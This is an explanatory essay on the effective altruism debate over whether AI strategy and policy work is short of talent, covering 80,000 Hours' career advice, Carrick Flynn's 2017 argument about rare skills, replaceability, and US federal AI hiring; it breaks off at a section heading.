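# Is AI Strategy and Policy Short of Talent? The Effective Altruism Debate and the Value of One More Hire

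## What the disagreement is about

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, including through their careers. It is small and has rich donors. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Benjamin Todd estimated that it had about 7,400 active members and about $46 billion in committed money, though a good part of that sum came from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed the following year. Since about 2015, people in the movement have argued over whether a shortage of people holds back work on artificial intelligence (AI) strategy and policy, and if so, which kinds of people are in short supply. The answer affects how much good one person does by taking such a job, because someone else might have filled it.

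Much of the argument concerns the advice of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people choose careers in which they can do good. It publishes a career guide, a podcast, a job board, profiles of the problems it thinks most pressing, and career reviews, including one of AI governance and policy.

The founders of effective altruism began by asking how to spend money well, and the movement's most distinctive career path was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. A member choosing between earning to give and working directly on a problem needs to know whether that work needs money or people more.

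### The work

Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) divides the work into strategy research, policy implementation and operations, and later writers have kept using this division. Flynn was then the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, and managed its AI strategy programme.

AI strategy research is the study of how humanity can best handle the arrival of advanced AI, including its political, economic and military sides. Miles Brundage, a research fellow at FHI, described a typical problem in Wiblin's 80,000 Hours interview, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (2017). Companies or countries competing to build advanced AI may skimp on safety for fear of losing the lead, so researchers look for an arrangement the rivals would have reason to accept. Brundage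 sketched one in which developers get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they submit to safety monitoring.

Some of this research comes before any such proposal. Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for work that clarifies questions in a field whose basic concepts and methods are not yet settled. Ben Garfinkel, whom Flynn quotes, gave the example of classifying the ways AI might develop, from slow piecemeal improvement to a sudden jump. With a good classification, people could say which scenarios a policy would help in.

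AI policy implementation is the work of putting AI policies into effect in government, companies and non-profits. It includes lobbying, communications and the allocation of funds. Jade Leung, who commented on a draft of Flynn's essay, noticed a gap between this work and strategy research. Before anyone lobbies for a measure, somebody has to compare the mechanisms that could carry out the strategy. For *Some talent needs in AI governance*, Sam Clarke (2023) spoke with a small number of people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies, and all of them were interested in candidates who could do this kind of policy development.

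AI governance work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos, briefs and reports, according to MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, though only a few of those interviews dealt with governance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) notes that people who work on American policy usually have to spend much of their time in Washington, that those who work on European policy will probably have to live in Brussels, and that some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree.

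Operations means building and running the institutions where researchers and policy staff work. Operations staff manage contracts, pay salaries, organise hiring rounds and choose the systems a growing team needs. Flynn thought this work was badly neglected.

Recent writers often treat AI policy as one part of AI safety, the wider field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm and also includes technical research. Much of the published evidence on hiring covers AI safety as a whole and may not hold for policy, since a shortage of machine-learning researchers does not imply a shortage of policy staff.

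### Talent-constrained and funding-constrained

An organisation or field is talent-constrained when it has money to hire but cannot find suitable people, and funding-constrained when it has suitable candidates but no money to hire them. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives the standard illustration of two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has less than $1 million a year, barely enough to cover its costs, and turns away several good people who applied on their own initiative. A further donation would help B a great deal and A very little, while another strong applicant would help only A. Most real organisations lie somewhere between the two.

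For whole causes, 80,000 Hours offered a more exact test in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). A cause is constrained by a type of talent if adding one paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than adding money equal to the worker's salary. To gauge this in biomedical research, 80,000 Hours asked four professors how much annual funding they would trade for one especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two professors named figures in the millions.

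At least one other definition is in use. In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* (2018), 80,000 Hours wrote that it and other organisations sometimes call an organisation talent-constrained when a person who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. Whether an organisation is talent-constrained then depends partly on what candidates could earn elsewhere, which plays no part in the example of A and B. Writers have switched between these meanings without noticing. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020), by the pseudonymous blogger agent18, reviewed the evidence on whether EA organisations lack talent. Agent18 later admitted that the meaning of the term in the essay was "all over the place".

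A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits output most, so that more of it would help more than more of anything else. It may be something other than money or talent. Several organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2018 reported that neither funding nor skills held them back. Such an organisation may lack managers, or a clear enough plan to know what new staff should do. It then lacks absorption capacity, which is the ability to select, train, manage and make good use of new staff. Another organisation may be short of both money and people, for instance if it could repeat a simple programme many times with little management but would need expensive specialists who are rare and hard to recognise.

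### A shortage in a field and a shortage in one organisation

AI policy as a field is short of people if more people working on it would do much more good than the equivalent money, whether they worked in a ministry, a university, a company, or an organisation that does not exist yet. An organisation is short of people if it has a post and a salary but cannot find anyone suitable. Either shortage can exist without the other. A think tank in Washington may fail to fill a post because it pays badly or wants an unusual mix of skills, even though the field has plenty of able people. The field may also need many more people while its organisations turn most applicants away because nobody has time to supervise them.

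The difference came up directly in February 2026, when Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why candidates with elite credentials could not find work in fields that supposedly needed them. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that a need for more people does not mean that organisations have the management capacity to take them on, and that many useful jobs lie outside EA organisations. Another commenter then asked whether the field therefore needed more jobs before anyone pushed for more people.

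That question has some force, because a shortage in the field is little help to a person who needs a job this year, and advice that mentions only the field will mislead them. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and judge the whole field by one post. Three hundred applications for a job at a well-known non-profit do not show that governments have enough staff who understand AI. A commenter on Kat Woods's *EA doesn’t have a talent gap* (2018) had already complained that the debate dwelt on organisations with an effective altruist label, which do only a small part of the work of doing good.

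### Replaceability

Replaceability is the degree to which a job's results would be the same if the next most likely candidate held it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the usual example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had turned the job down, someone else would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients. The surgeon's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise, is therefore less than 100 lives.

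jefftk, in *Replaceability*, follows a surgeon who leaves the profession halfway. At two life-saving operations a week, she would save about 4,000 people between the ages of 25 and 70. She retires at 47, and the 2,000 people on whom she would still have operated do not die. Her colleagues work somewhat more until the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save those patients.

If suitable people are scarce, a job that one candidate declines will stay empty or go to someone much less able, so whoever takes it adds most of what the job produces. If suitable people are plentiful, the runner-up would have done the job nearly as well, so whoever takes it adds little to that job.

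However, the runner-up for one post may take another and push out a third person, who moves on in turn. A full estimate of a hire's value would have to follow this series of moves, called a displacement chain. 80,000 Hours also pointed out that the surgeon example shows that a person's true impact is smaller than their direct impact, but not how much smaller, and that even half of a very large impact is still large.

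### The debate since 2015

In November 2015, 80,000 Hours called the movement's preference for filling funding gaps over talent gaps one of its more serious mistakes. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that might eventually give away as much as $8 billion, planned to increase its grants steeply, and 80,000 Hours saw no comparable growth in the number of people able to do the work. The argument turned to AI policy in June 2017, when Wiblin published the interview with Brundage to accompany Brundage's career guide for people entering the field. That September, Flynn argued that the field mainly needed a few people with rare skills. 80,000 Hours moved in the same direction in November 2018, when it proposed referring to specific skills instead of "talent". Complaints from applicants followed. In February 2019, the pseudonymous *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) described 20 applications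 that took seven to eight weeks of full-time work and led to no offer, although few of the jobs concerned AI. The essay by agent18 appeared in March 2020. The argument revived in mid-2025 with *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, in which Siobhan Ball (2025) reported applying for about 25 roles since January, every one of which had drawn hundreds of candidates. Nick's post followed in February 2026. That spring, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and found surprisingly little up-to-date information about what governance organisations need.

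### Four views and three points of dispute

People in this debate hold four views of the shortage. Some think AI policy needs many more people and the movement should urge able newcomers to enter it. Others think only rare skills are short, so the field can urgently need a few kinds of people yet have no immediate use for most applicants. A third group thinks the problem is that employers cannot absorb more people, however good the applicants are. A fourth group, many of them disappointed applicants, thinks there is no general shortage because good candidates already outnumber the jobs. These views can overlap, and Flynn blamed both a shortage of rare skills and a lack of institutional capacity.

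They disagree about whether to credit a hire with everything the job produces, the margin over the runner-up, or the net result of the whole chain of displacements the hire sets off. They also make different assumptions about how good the runner-up is and where that person goes after losing the post. Finally, they disagree about how well the people who run projects can judge what they lack, which matters because much of the evidence for a shortage comes from interviews and surveys of those people.

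## The view that AI policy needs many more people

80,000 Hours has made the fullest case for this view. It argues that AI policy could use hundreds more people, most of whom would work for governments, universities and companies that already have the money to pay them.

### Talent gaps and AI strategists

In its 2015 article on talent gaps, 80,000 Hours doubted that the founders of effective altruism would have settled on the same causes if they had begun by asking which job a talented young person should take. A philanthropist cannot easily buy better relations between the United States and China, for example, but a young person can join the foreign service and become an expert. 80,000 Hours made a similar case for government in general, which is rarely a good place to donate. Civil servants often oversee budgets of tens of millions of dollars a year, and a slightly more capable or public-spirited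 one might do a lot of good with that money. 80,000 Hours called these areas promising and hardly explored, but did not go as far as calling them high-impact.

A footnote gives one reason why money might not be enough, though 80,000 Hours described the argument as especially uncertain. Employers often cannot tell whether the people they pay are acting in their interest, which economists call a principal-agent problem. Suppose a donor pays computer scientists who do not care about existential risks to study the risks of AI. Because the questions are vague and daily progress is hard to see, the donor may conclude that only people who care deeply about the subject are worth hiring, and there are few of them.

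Its evidence on AI in 2015 concerned safety research more than policy. Elon Musk had recently donated $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy had added only $1 million because it judged that this would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. FHI and a similar centre at Cambridge had raised large grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. On policy, two members of the movement had asked 15 leaders of effective altruist organisations what talent they needed, and in-depth knowledge of the policy world came up more than once.

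The June 2017 interview has the words "desperate need" in its title, but Brundage mostly described unsolved problems to Wiblin, such as how to keep rival developers from skimping on safety. The field had principles, such as avoiding an arms race, but no proposal that anyone could put into effect. Brundage also thought governments should have some in-house experts who could deal with a crisis.

Brundage was more guarded about jobs, and described posts at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI as "pretty competitive". When Wiblin remarked that few groups were hiring, Brundage listed several university centres and advised people who could not find the right post at once to work in a neighbouring field. Wiblin asked for a vacancy that Brundage wanted someone to fill, and Brundage named a policy researcher post at DeepMind. But Brundage expected openings to multiply, because they had just done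 so in technical AI safety. About three years earlier, some graduate students had avoided that field because they doubted there would be any jobs, but by 2017 the top laboratories were hiring. The claim of a "desperate need" thus combined a judgement that the problems were important with a forecast that hiring would grow. The forecast has held up fairly well, since several employers that appear later in this debate were founded after 2017.

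### The case for the US government

*The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (Bowerman, 2019) set out this view in most detail. Bowerman argued that the US government would probably be a key actor in the development of advanced AI, and that things were more likely to go well if more thoughtful people inside it understood the technology and cared about its long-term effects. 80,000 Hours based the article on conversations with three senior officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, several outside advisers to government, and researchers and foundation staff. According to the article, there was "room for hundreds of people" to build expertise in roles that might one day let them work on the most relevant parts of AI policy.

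The July 2023 revision of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) explains how it arrives at a need for hundreds of people. At least 20 senior offices are likely to be involved in AI policy, and each should have a senior person who knows the subject. If a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching such a post, about 200 people would need to start this career to fill all 20 (20 ÷ 0.10). 80,000 Hours also wanted dozens or perhaps hundreds of academics to study AI policy, as is already the case for nuclear weapons and biosecurity.

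Both inputs are guesses. If each entrant had a 5% chance of reaching a senior post, filling the same 20 offices would take 400 entrants, and at 20% it would take only 100. The 200 is also the number of careers worth starting, not the number of vacancies, and about 180 of those people would never reach the senior post that justifies the estimate. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that an ideal headcount ignores what people could do elsewhere, and that each additional expert is worth less than the last. But it thought the field was still far from the point where adding people would stop being a top priority.

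80,000 Hours estimated how much one official can affect by dividing the discretionary federal budget by the number of people at each level of seniority. This gives $700,000 a year for every federal employee outside the postal service, $4.6 million for each one working in Washington, and $425 million for each of about 4,000 political appointees. (These figures imply a budget of about $1.7 trillion; using the article's stated budget of $1.2 trillion would lower them by about 30%.) 80,000 Hours treated the results as upper bounds, because an appointee, the appointee's deputy and a junior analyst cannot all control the same dollar. Most of the mid-level and senior employees it spoke to could recall having a large positive impact, in some cases by saving hundreds of millions of dollars, though it had not been able to vet these stories.

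80,000 Hours offered similar evidence of a shortage. Senior staff in government and at AI companies said they struggled to find qualified people, and speakers had lamented the government's lack of AI expertise at every conference on national security and technology that 80,000 Hours had attended. Much of this demand was probably for engineers, though employers also seemed to want policy staff with technical knowledge. 80,000 Hours also argued that government posts should be easier to get than equally influential posts in industry. Well-paid jobs attract fierce competition because everybody would like more money, it reasoned, while few people have a selfish reason to want influence over a federal budget. The argument is reasonable, but 80,000 Hours offered no counts of applicants to support it.

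### Posts that others pay for

Supporters of this view argue that existing institutions can pay for most of the hundreds of people they want to recruit. Governments, universities and companies will make most of the important decisions about AI, and they already employ people to prepare those decisions. Donors cannot buy these posts for people with the right concerns, but such people can apply for them. They reason that the number of people who could usefully enter AI policy therefore depends on the number of relevant posts at these institutions, which is far more than effective altruist donors could fund. They also believe that few of the people now in these posts know much about advanced AI or think much about its worst risks, so a newcomer who did both would use the same salary and authority to better effect.

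In 2020, 80,000 Hours called posts in government, universities and other existing institutions talent-constrained, meaning that hundreds of people could take them without the movement needing more funding. Later that year, in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) discussed where able people could go if they could not get jobs at the movement's central organisations. Todd thought that "many hundreds or even thousands of people" could work in government and policy, although they would need to be more independent, since they might be on their own.

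"Talent-constrained" here means short of applicants with particular knowledge and concerns, a shortage the employer may not be aware of. This differs from the case of an organisation that searches for a year without finding anyone suitable. A ministry that fills every vacancy within a month would still be talent-constrained if nobody it hired understood advanced AI.

Policy posts can also cost the movement money. In January 2019, the month of Bowerman's article, Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Governments do not always have money for the posts they want. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department hired Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. According to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024), the agency housing the department's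 new AI Safety Institute was short of cash and was asking Congress for $65 million.

The most concrete example of jobs funded by others was the Joint AI Center, which the Defense Department established in June 2018. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2019 that this centre alone was "apparently" looking to hire up to 200 people. In 2020, a blogger who had rejected most of the movement's claims of talent shortages accepted its claim about US policy, largely because of this figure.

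The centre is an awkward example because its main aim was to speed up the delivery of military AI capabilities, according to *JAIC* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, described the same mission to reporters in JAIC's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan Media Briefing on AI-Related Initiatives* (2019). Nextgov's *Pentagon Sets Big Goals for Its New AI Center* (2018) reported that the department hoped to attract many talented technologists, though it also wanted help in drawing up ethical and safety principles. A year later Shanahan planned to give one of the posts to an ethicist, according to MilitarySpot's *DoD Seeks Ethicist to Guide Deployment of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Most of the 200 recruits would probably have worked on getting AI into military use faster. Someone mainly worried about an arms race might have done some good there,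 but the vacancies are not evidence of that. 80,000 Hours dropped the example from the passage on skills shortages when it revised the article.

### Whether such candidates would change decisions

The same doubt applies to government posts in general. An employer can have a vacancy to fill even if a candidate who worries about catastrophic risk would make the same decisions as whoever else might get the job. 80,000 Hours conceded that it did not know how much a concern for the long-term outcomes of AI would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official. The officials' stories, if accurate, show that an official can move a great deal of money, but not whether a colleague with other motives would have moved it the same way.

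Officials are also constrained by their superiors. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from November 2025, warns that all White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever they think of them. Federal agencies answer to both the president and Congress, and have cultures that resist change. An official would also have to be in the right office when a decision came up, and it is hard to predict years ahead which office that will be. For such reasons, the 2019 article predicted that the median person in AI policy would have little social impact. It recommended the career because of the small chance of a very large effect, and advised anyone offered a policy job at a leading AI company to choose it over a similarly senior one in Washington.

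80,000 Hours replies that elected politicians are generalists, so they depend on specialists to tell them which problems deserve attention and what could be done about them, and to carry out their orders. The federal employees it interviewed said they had seldom been responsible for something remarkably good. More often, they had stopped a policy that would have accidentally done harm. An official can do this without defying anyone, since ministers usually don't want the harm either, but it takes skill to notice the flaw in time.

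Timing also matters. The 2025 guide describes how COVID-19 turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight. Anyone who started learning the subject then was probably too late. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* adds that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas, which favours having people in place before the ideas are developed. It also lists a higher risk of inadvertent harm in this work than on most other AI governance paths.

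This reply is convincing about the value of technical knowledge. If nobody else in a department understands how companies train and test AI models, one person who does can prevent mistakes that colleagues would miss. But an engineer with no particular interest in catastrophic risk could prevent many of the same mistakes. An official's own aims matter most where the job allows discretion and superiors cannot easily check the work, such as when choosing which risks to study or which experts to consult. The principal-agent argument of 2015 applies to these choices, because a government that cannot monitor them has to rely on the official's judgement. Posts with that much discretion tend to be senior, and the article itself estimates that nine in ten entrants will not reach one.

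### Demand in Washington since 2024

The US government has since tried to recruit AI specialists on the scale that 80,000 Hours had in mind. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 began a hiring drive called the AI talent surge. By April 2024 thousands of AI professionals had applied for federal posts, according to the *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024). The full report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, recorded more than 150 hires into AI and related roles, and projected that special programmes for technologists would bring in 94 people by the summer. In July Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* (2024) put the total at more than 200.

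These numbers support one half of the view and cast doubt on the other. The government created hundreds of posts at its own expense, but it had no difficulty attracting applicants. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, about 13 people had applied for each one hired by April. Some applicants may have been unsuitable, and not all the jobs were in policy. Some recruits wrote rules for the government's own use of AI, while others worked on the electricity grid or on speeding up permits.

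More recent assessments still describe a shortage and trace much of it to the way the government hires. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), from the think tank LawAI, concluded that the government has too few AI security specialists to respond to a national security crisis and cannot bring in outsiders quickly, because hiring typically takes months. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes that federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even to average AI specialists. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* says bureaucratic procedures deter qualified candidates. For the armed forces, ARI's *America's military is racing to integrate AI* proposes a reserve of outside experts who already hold security clearances and could start at short notice.

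If low pay and slow hiring cause the shortage, a general appeal for more people will not end it. Yet effective altruists may be able to help most with these jobs, because they have an unusual reason to accept a lower salary and a long wait. However, most federal jobs require US citizenship.

A less encouraging example is the federal body closest to the movement's concerns, which tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration was planning to move three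 of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

A centre this small could plainly use more staff, but more applicants would not give it more posts, which depend on Congress and the president. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorise money for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately. The turmoil also affects how much a new recruit can achieve, since somebody who joined in the spring would have seen a director come and go by midsummer.

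Many of the jobs that 80,000 Hours now recommends do not have AI in the title. The 2025 guide advises people early in their careers to avoid "tunnel vision" on AI and to look for places where they will meet useful people and learn how policy gets made. An intern in Congress will not specialise in AI and will spend much of their time answering phones, but may advance faster afterwards. Congressional staff jobs often require only a bachelor's degree. White House jobs are much harder to get. Few of its roughly 2,000 staff began their careers there, and under Biden 41% of mid-level and senior staff had Ivy League degrees. A count of AI policy vacancies would therefore miss many of the openings this view relies on, and would not show how many years it may take to move from one of them to a job that matters for AI.

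### Policy fellowships

Fellowships are a quicker way into policy work. They train people for it or place them in government offices for a limited time, and they can bypass much of the normal hiring process. In 2017, Brundage recommended the American Association for the Advancement of Science's fellowship, which sends scientists to Congress and the executive branch. The 2025 guide suggests two others, Horizon and TechCongress, for people who think the main decisions on AI will come within three to five years.

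Fellowships now supply more people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identified roughly 15 to 20 AI safety fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and guessed that the number who finish each year is in the mid-hundreds. If that is right, one year's fellows outnumber the 200 people in the 2019 estimate. They are not all American, and many will go to think tanks or companies, so they have not filled the 20 senior offices. But the claim that the field is a long way from having enough entrants was made when there were far fewer programmes, so it needs new evidence.

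*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a summary by Chris Clay which suggests that around 80% of alumni of several technical and governance programmes went on to careers in AI safety. The review urges caution about the figure, for reasons Clay also gives. The figure combines researchers with policy staff, so it does not show how many alumni got government jobs, and some alumni would have entered the field anyway.

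## The view that only rare skills are short

A few hundred new fellows a year will help AI policy only if they can do the work the field needs next. Carrick Flynn of FHI argued in September 2017 that most newcomers could not do that work, however able they were, because the field first needed a kind of research that very few people can do. Later writers dropped much of his argument but kept its main claim, that AI policy is short of particular skills and has little immediate use for talent in general.

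### Flynn's argument

Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* begins with questions that a good AI strategy would have to answer, such as how to dampen arms races in AI, how open researchers should be about their results, how rival states might come to trust each other, and whether advanced AI would concentrate power in one place or spread it across several. The answers depend on one another, and nobody had settled on terms for discussing the questions, so a researcher could not simply pick one and apply the usual methods of economics or political science.

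Few people can make progress on questions in that state. Flynn thought disentanglement research took its own aptitude, as languages and mathematics do, and that this aptitude was only loosely related to other talents. Flynn had tried the work and failed, and had watched much cleverer people struggle with it. Flynn's example of someone who could do it was Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Flynn could appreciate Bostrom's work as one appreciates a great novel, without knowing how to write one. Flynn thought the only good sign that people could do such research was that they had already done it.

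Flynn thought most policy work had to wait for the results, because nobody knew whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI laboratory, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He distrusted ordinary political instincts on these questions, having heard at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and antitrust law might do harm and that invasive surveillance might do good. Mistakes would also be hard to undo, because a legislature seldom passes the exact opposite of a law it has just adopted.

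Flynn thought only three recommendations were safe: governments should fund safety research, commit to the common good, and avoid arms races. Flynn tentatively added a fourth, which was to pay for joint research projects in neutral countries. Brundage, who read a draft, had doubts about the fourth because a big new project might leak information and politicise the subject.

Flynn concluded that a large majority of the people interested in AI policy would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term. The exceptions were people who could do disentanglement research, operations staff, and several kinds of specialist. The specialists Flynn wanted were people who knew Chinese politics or China's machine-learning researchers, experts in international relations, forecasting, law and quantitative social science, and people who had worked at a high level in policy or defence.

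Flynn advised everyone else to build up their skills and look for positions of influence, especially in the US government. Once the strategy became clear, there might be only a short time to act on it, and the field would then need a great many people at once. 80,000 Hours gave most readers nearly the same advice, to go into government, but differed from Flynn on what they could usefully do once they got there.

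Some readers of the draft doubted that disentanglement research was so central. Flynn thought the disagreement was about how many well-defined questions were left and how much answering them would help. If there were many such questions, ordinary researchers could be useful right away, and the rest of the argument would be much weaker.

### Mapping the ways AI might develop

Several readers complained that they could not tell what disentanglement research was. One had searched FHI's website for the term and found nothing. The clearest illustration is Ben Garfinkel's example of classifying the ways AI might develop, which Flynn put in an endnote.

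People who argued about AI policy in 2017 had very different ideas of how advanced AI would arrive. Garfinkel expected something other than steady improvement or a sudden jump. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, who had all written about the future of AI, each had a different picture but struggled to explain it precisely to one another. Terms such as "recursive self-improvement" were too vague to help. Their pictures together also didn't cover all the possibilities.

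To sort this out, a researcher would have to find the features on which the scenarios differ, such as the speed of progress or the number of leading developers, then define the terms and check that the scenarios left no large gaps. People could then compare policies scenario by scenario, which was Garfinkel's aim. For example, a rule might tighten each time AI systems reach a new level of capability. If progress is gradual, regulators can see each level coming, but after a sudden jump the rule may tighten too late. Two officials who disagree about the rule could check whether their underlying disagreement is about the speed of progress.

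None of these steps requires rare technical knowledge. Choosing the features is hard because no established method shows which ones matter. When a reader asked which existing disciplines came closest, the answer in the comments was very good analytic philosophy, Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's work in economics. That is a high standard, since both men won the Nobel prize in economics.

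### Work for dozens or hundreds

Flynn claimed that any advance in this research would multiply its effect by "creating jobs" for dozens or hundreds of other researchers and implementers. Clarifying one question would yield several that ordinary researchers could study. The answers would point to particular policies, which lobbyists, lawyers and officials could then push for. Flynn compared them to builders who cannot frame a house until someone has finished the foundation.

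The essay offers no calculation for "dozens or hundreds", but the claim depends on a person's chance of success. If one success would put 100 people to work, someone with a 10% chance would add ten workers on average. Someone with a 1% chance would add one, which is no better than taking an ordinary job in the field, if one is available. By Flynn's own account, hardly anyone can know their chance before they have succeeded, so most readers cannot use the multiplier to decide whether to try.

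The gain also depends on when someone else would have cleared up the same question. If that would have happened two years later, the gain is that 100 people start this work two years earlier, rather than 100 whole careers. Employers also need enough money and managers to take them on.

### Objections in the comments

The longest reply to Flynn's essay came from a commenter who claimed an inside view of Washington and agreed with most of the essay, but not with its advice to hold back. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and Washington think tanks were already hiring for AI programmes. The commenter argued that if careful people proposed nothing, governments would adopt the proposals of less careful people, who would also gain a reputation and be listened to the next time. Flynn had argued for waiting because policies are hard to reverse, but the commenter pointed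 out that a bad policy introduced by somebody else in the meantime would be just as hard to reverse.

This is a good objection, but moving first helps only if the early proposal is better than the one it displaces. Someone who has no idea whether a national AI laboratory would be good or bad gains nothing by suggesting it first. The commenter's best example didn't require such specific policy knowledge. Officials who first hear of AI as a safety problem may, for years, think about it differently from those who first hear of it as a military advantage, and Flynn's three safe recommendations would have been enough for that first conversation.

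Another reader, who knew the medical establishment, doubted that theory was the right tool. The reader wrote that if ten clever effective altruists drew up hypotheses about how medicine works as an institution, someone with years of experience could refute them in minutes. Governments and AI companies are complicated organisations too, so experience of working in them might be what is scarce. That seems right for some questions and wrong for others. A ministry's staff can judge whether it would really enforce an inspection rule, but what the inspectors should look for depends partly on how AI develops, and insiders have no special knowledge of that.

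A third reader asked whether it was reasonable to expect anyone to settle the questions at all. The chance to influence some policies might last only one to five years, and nobody can foresee every way a policy might fail. It might be better to start, watch what happens and correct the mistakes. This approach works for a reporting requirement, which a government can amend after a year, but it is a poor one for policies that could start an arms race.

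The fourth objection was that if nobody can recognise the skill until a person has succeeded, employers can hire only the few people who already have, and the supply never grows. One reader proposed testing applicants by having Bostrom set a tangled question, which they would answer in an essay of one or two pages. Most essays would fail within a paragraph or two, and the rest would deserve a careful reading. The reader also complained that Flynn had described a problem while discouraging nearly everyone from working on it.

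The test would have required few resources, but there were too few known successes to check whether a short essay predicted good work on a problem that takes years. Flynn suggested something similar but less organised, in which readers unsure of their ability would find a suitable question, try to untangle it, and send in the result if it went well. Both approaches require someone to give unproven people time to try.

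The essay is now labeled "No longer endorsed", with no reason given. In 2020 a reader asked Flynn whether the questions had become clearer and the jobs more numerous, but nobody answered in the thread, so it is unclear which part of the argument Flynn gave up. Flynn's later career may offer a clue. According to the staff profile *Carrick Flynn*, Flynn became a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the think tank that Open Philanthropy helped launch in 2019. The profile links to work on multilateral controls on semiconductor manufacturing, the sort of concrete policy that Flynn had mostly put on hold in the 2017 essay.

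### What governments did without waiting

Governments began to act on AI before anyone had settled the strategic questions. The United States issued an executive order in October 2023 and had an AI Safety Institute by the following April. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 presented AI as critical to the government's missions, especially growth. This was the opening Flynn had told people to prepare for, but it came without the clear strategy that was supposed to precede it.

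Flynn's advice to prepare has held up much better than the advice to wait. In October 2023, someone who had spent the previous six years learning how a federal agency works was in a good position, unlike someone who had spent them waiting for a settled strategy, which still did not exist. The fear that early policies would be hard to reverse also looks too general. The later upheaval at the American institute suggests that some early choices are easy to undo, including ones that people worried about catastrophic risk might have liked to keep.

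### From "talent" to particular skills

80,000 Hours took up part of Flynn's argument in November 2018, when its article on nine misconceptions about talent gaps named four kinds of people who were scarce in work on AI:

- machine-learning researchers who understand AI safety, above all those who can do field-defining work
- operations staff who can run a small non-profit or an academic institute and understand the long-term issues
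- strategy and policy researchers who can do disentanglement research
- people with the expertise and standing to hold influential government posts, who also know and care about the issue

Flynn's rare skill had become one of four items. Two months later, 80,000 Hours would say that the US government had room for hundreds of the people described in the last item. The two views are therefore closer than they seem, because a field can have room for hundreds of people even when such people are hard to find.

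80,000 Hours also concluded that a talent gap may be evidence that most people cannot easily help, because the more specific the profile, the harder it is to fill. Its readers had often missed this point. A typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3% to 30%. The people it rejected might be extremely talented in other ways.

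Higher pay does not always solve the problem. Suppose an organisation has ten staff on equal salaries and must raise pay by 10% to attract one more person. If it gives everyone the raise, the ten raises together cost one old salary and the new hire costs 1.1, so adding the eleventh person costs 2.1 times the old salary.

Hiring needs can also change faster than people can train for them. Some posts that would have been hard to fill two years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell which were best. Organisations tend to describe the shortages they expect over the next year or so, but someone choosing what to study needs to know what will be scarce in five to twenty years. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to its 2015 article on talent gaps, warning that the article might mislead people who read it without these clarifications.

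### Strategy research after Flynn

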